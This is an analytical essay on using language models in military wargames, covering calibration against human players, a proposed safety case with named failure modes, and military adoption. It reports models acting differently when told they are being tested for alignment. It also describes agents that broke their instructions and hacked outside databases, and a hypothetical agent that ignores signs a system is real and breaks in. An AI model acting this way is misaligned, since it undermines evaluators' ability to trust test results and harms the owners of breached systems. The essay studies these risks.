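Researchers could look for the source of a model's behaviour in wargames played by models, but they disagree about whether these count as wargames. Panda and Reddie see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under uncertainty and competitive pressure. There has never been a nuclear war between states to learn from, so researchers put people in an imaginary one. The players bring professional habits, tolerance for risk and beliefs that they might never mention in an interview. How they reach a decision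 can matter more than the decision itself, for example if they discount a certain kind of intelligence or become more aggressive in a team.

Panda and Reddie therefore call it a "category error" to treat a game between models as a wargame in this sense. They think the mistake comes from seeing wargaming as a search for the best strategy. They would rather use models to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions, help umpires and analyse the notes afterwards. Cohen's *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026) is also sceptical, and argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are.

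League and Dawson agree that games played only by models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. But they would define wargaming as the study of decision-makers rather than the study of humans, because they expect teams of people and AI systems to make many future decisions. They compare leaving out the AI to simulating a crisis aboard *Star Trek*'s Enterprise with the captain but without Data, the android officer. They also think a state could gain an advantage by studying the models its rivals use.

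Much of this dispute is about terminology, but the difference between imitation and goal pursuit matters in practice when deciding whose behaviour a game is meant to tell us about. A designer who wants a stand-in for a foreign government needs a model that imitates that government well, including its mistakes. A model that always calculated the best move would be a poor substitute for a tired and divided cabinet. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluated an AI system as the adversary in a NATO wargame about an Arctic crisis. If people play the other side, researchers can use such a game to study both human judgement and the machine's behaviour.

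League and Dawson worry mainly about calibration. Suppose a model escalates in 30 per cent of games, and human experts would escalate in 20 per cent of the same games. With 100 games, the standard error of the model's measured rate would be about 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.5. The model would still differ from the experts by 10 points, and its games alone would not show this difference.

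They suggest comparing models with mathematically optimal play, historical decisions and human players, but accept that none of these fully solves the problem. The comparisons also measure different things. A model that plays optimally may be a capable strategist without resembling any real government, and a faithful imitator of human players may give poor advice.

### Matlin's demand for a safety case

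Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that a wargame using language models shouldn't inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if outsiders can check it. Until such a case exists, Matlin would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test the AI agents that might influence decisions.

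Matlin is concerned with games in which models both play and judge the results, so their text determines what a country attempts and what happens next. Matlin names five ways such a game can fail. Other experiments help illustrate the problems these names describe, if the names are read in their ordinary sense.

Decision laundering would make a choice someone already favoured look like the result of independent analysis. An official who wants a strike could give the model an uncompromising objective, run the game and present the simulated strike as the model's finding.

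Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why the umpire ruled as it did. Payne used fixed rules for territory and accidents, so readers can work out how those rules affected the results. When a language model decides what a blockade achieves, there may be no rule to inspect.

Role collapse occurs when a player stops behaving like the person or country it represents. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, for example, simulated pacifists and sociopaths made much the same decisions.

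In escalation-through-adjudication, the umpire's rulings would make a conflict more severe, rather than the players' choices. If an umpire overstated the severity of events by 10 per cent each turn and the players matched the reported severity, the conflict would be almost four times as severe after 14 turns, although neither player had meant to escalate.

A model that lacks strategic imagination leaves good options unexplored. Possible examples are the French invasions of Russia in League and Dawson's games and the lack of any concessions in Payne's tournament.

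Matlin argues that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings, and that wargames can expose failures but aren't safety cases themselves. Even if a model stayed peaceful in a thousand games, the developer would have to explain why it held back in order to argue that it would also be peaceful in a real crisis. If the model was pursuing an objective that happened to favour peace, the safety case would have to cover every objective a user might set. If it was imitating cautious diplomats, the case would have to cover unfamiliar situations and wording.

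It seems reasonable to hold models to a stricter standard than human wargames, which governments already learn from without a safety case, at least when the results will influence decisions about force. League and Dawson think researchers should judge AI players against human play, not perfection, and point out that human players have biases too. But a single model could advise many headquarters at once and repeat the same error in all of them, whereas a human wargame usually involves a few dozen people whose backgrounds the organisers know.

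### Does conduct in a game predict conduct outside it?

A safety case based on wargames also has to assume that models behave similarly when the stakes are real. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) dismisses any extrapolation from Payne's tournament because the scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation. This is a good reason not to infer how models would handle a routine border dispute, but a weaker reason not to infer how they would advise in a nuclear crisis, which would also be extreme.

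A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt described five factors, such as the probability of success, as either low or high, which gave 32 combinations. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for every combination. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added to the prompt, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

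The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing to go to war. The sentence also changed which factors mattered. The table shows how far the rating moved, in standard deviations, when each factor went from low to high. Success and domestic support raised the ratings, and the other factors lowered them.

| Factor | Ordinary prompt | Told of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
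| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Success, domestic support and military deaths all counted for less, and the change in the weight of civilian victims could be due to chance. The models therefore didn't simply become more humane, although civilian victims replaced the probability of success as the most important factor for nine of them.

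The result doesn't show that the models were hiding their real preferences. The added sentence mentions a test but also indicates which values the tester has in mind. A model could have taken it as an instruction to be humane, tried to earn a good assessment or imitated the way people write in an ethics exam. Chupilkin acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". A useful comparison would be to tell the models they were being tested for strategic skill. If their ratings rose, the kind of test would matter more than the fact of being tested.

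A wargame can resemble a test even without such a sentence. Numbered menus of actions and countries named after colours are obvious clues. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovarik, Chen and colleagues argue that evaluations must allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically if the results are to be informative about real use. Chupilkin more modestly recommends running each evaluation with and without an obvious sign of its purpose and publishing the difference.

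A model may also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a game. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills and tells the model that everything it encounters is simulated, but a configuration error has connected the model to the internet. The model might notice signs that a system is real, ignore them and break in. Break-ins by AI agents have a precedent, since Breakthrough Journal describes agents that violated their instructions and hacked into outside databases.

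The imagined case would weaken the argument that a model's conduct is harmless because it happens in a game. Either goal pursuit or imitation could explain it. A model pursuing its task would have a reason to ignore signs that the situation was real, because taking them seriously would mean stopping. A model imitating the participants in a security exercise might treat every system it encountered as part of the exercise. Training that rewards stopping when in doubt would address the first cause more directly, and training on examples of exercises that turn out to be real would address the second. Cutting the internet connection would prevent the break-in whatever the cause.

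Some behaviour may appear only in ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before using its Mythos Preview model more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, when staff were monitoring the model in use. The Institute concludes that developers should rely less on testing before release and more on gradual deployment with continuous monitoring.

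Tests must also use the same version of the system that will be deployed. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 136 military scenarios, found catastrophic failures after 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model can run on smaller hardware. A test result from a company's data centre may therefore not apply to a compressed copy at a forward base. *WARBENCH* concludes that current frontier models aren't ready to make tactical decisions unsupervised.

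### Advice and authority in military use

Militaries already use language models, though the public evidence is mostly about support for human decisions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that the American military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, and that xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* reports that the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the war between the United States and Iran.

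Helping to prioritise a target is different from having the authority to attack it. In *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, Daitzman discusses a sworn declaration that places Grok close to American targeting work against Iran, but finds that the public record doesn't establish that Grok selected targets, authorised strikes or fired weapons.

There is even less evidence that language models advise on nuclear decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy to connect command systems across the armed forces, including nuclear command, control and communications, and to use AI to organise and analyse incoming information. The strategy shows how AI analysis could come to inform nuclear decisions, but not that a language model gives nuclear advice today. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the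 keys to missile silos, but expects models to increasingly advise human strategists. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, also expects people to mostly keep the final say over nuclear force, and suggests using wargames to find out how AI advice influences them.

Leaving the final say to a human may protect people less than it seems to. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question, which can make decision-makers less likely to use their own expertise. Time pressure makes this worse, for example when an officer has to approve 300 targets in a ten-hour shift and has two minutes for each.

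IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that these systems shape the available choices before a person becomes involved. An AI adviser that avoided concessions, as the models in Payne's tournament did, might leave them off the list of options it prepares for a president. The president could then choose only among ways to continue the conflict. Requiring every list to include a way to withdraw would help, whatever caused the omission. How fairly the adviser described that option would still depend on the goal it was pursuing or the behaviour it was imitating.
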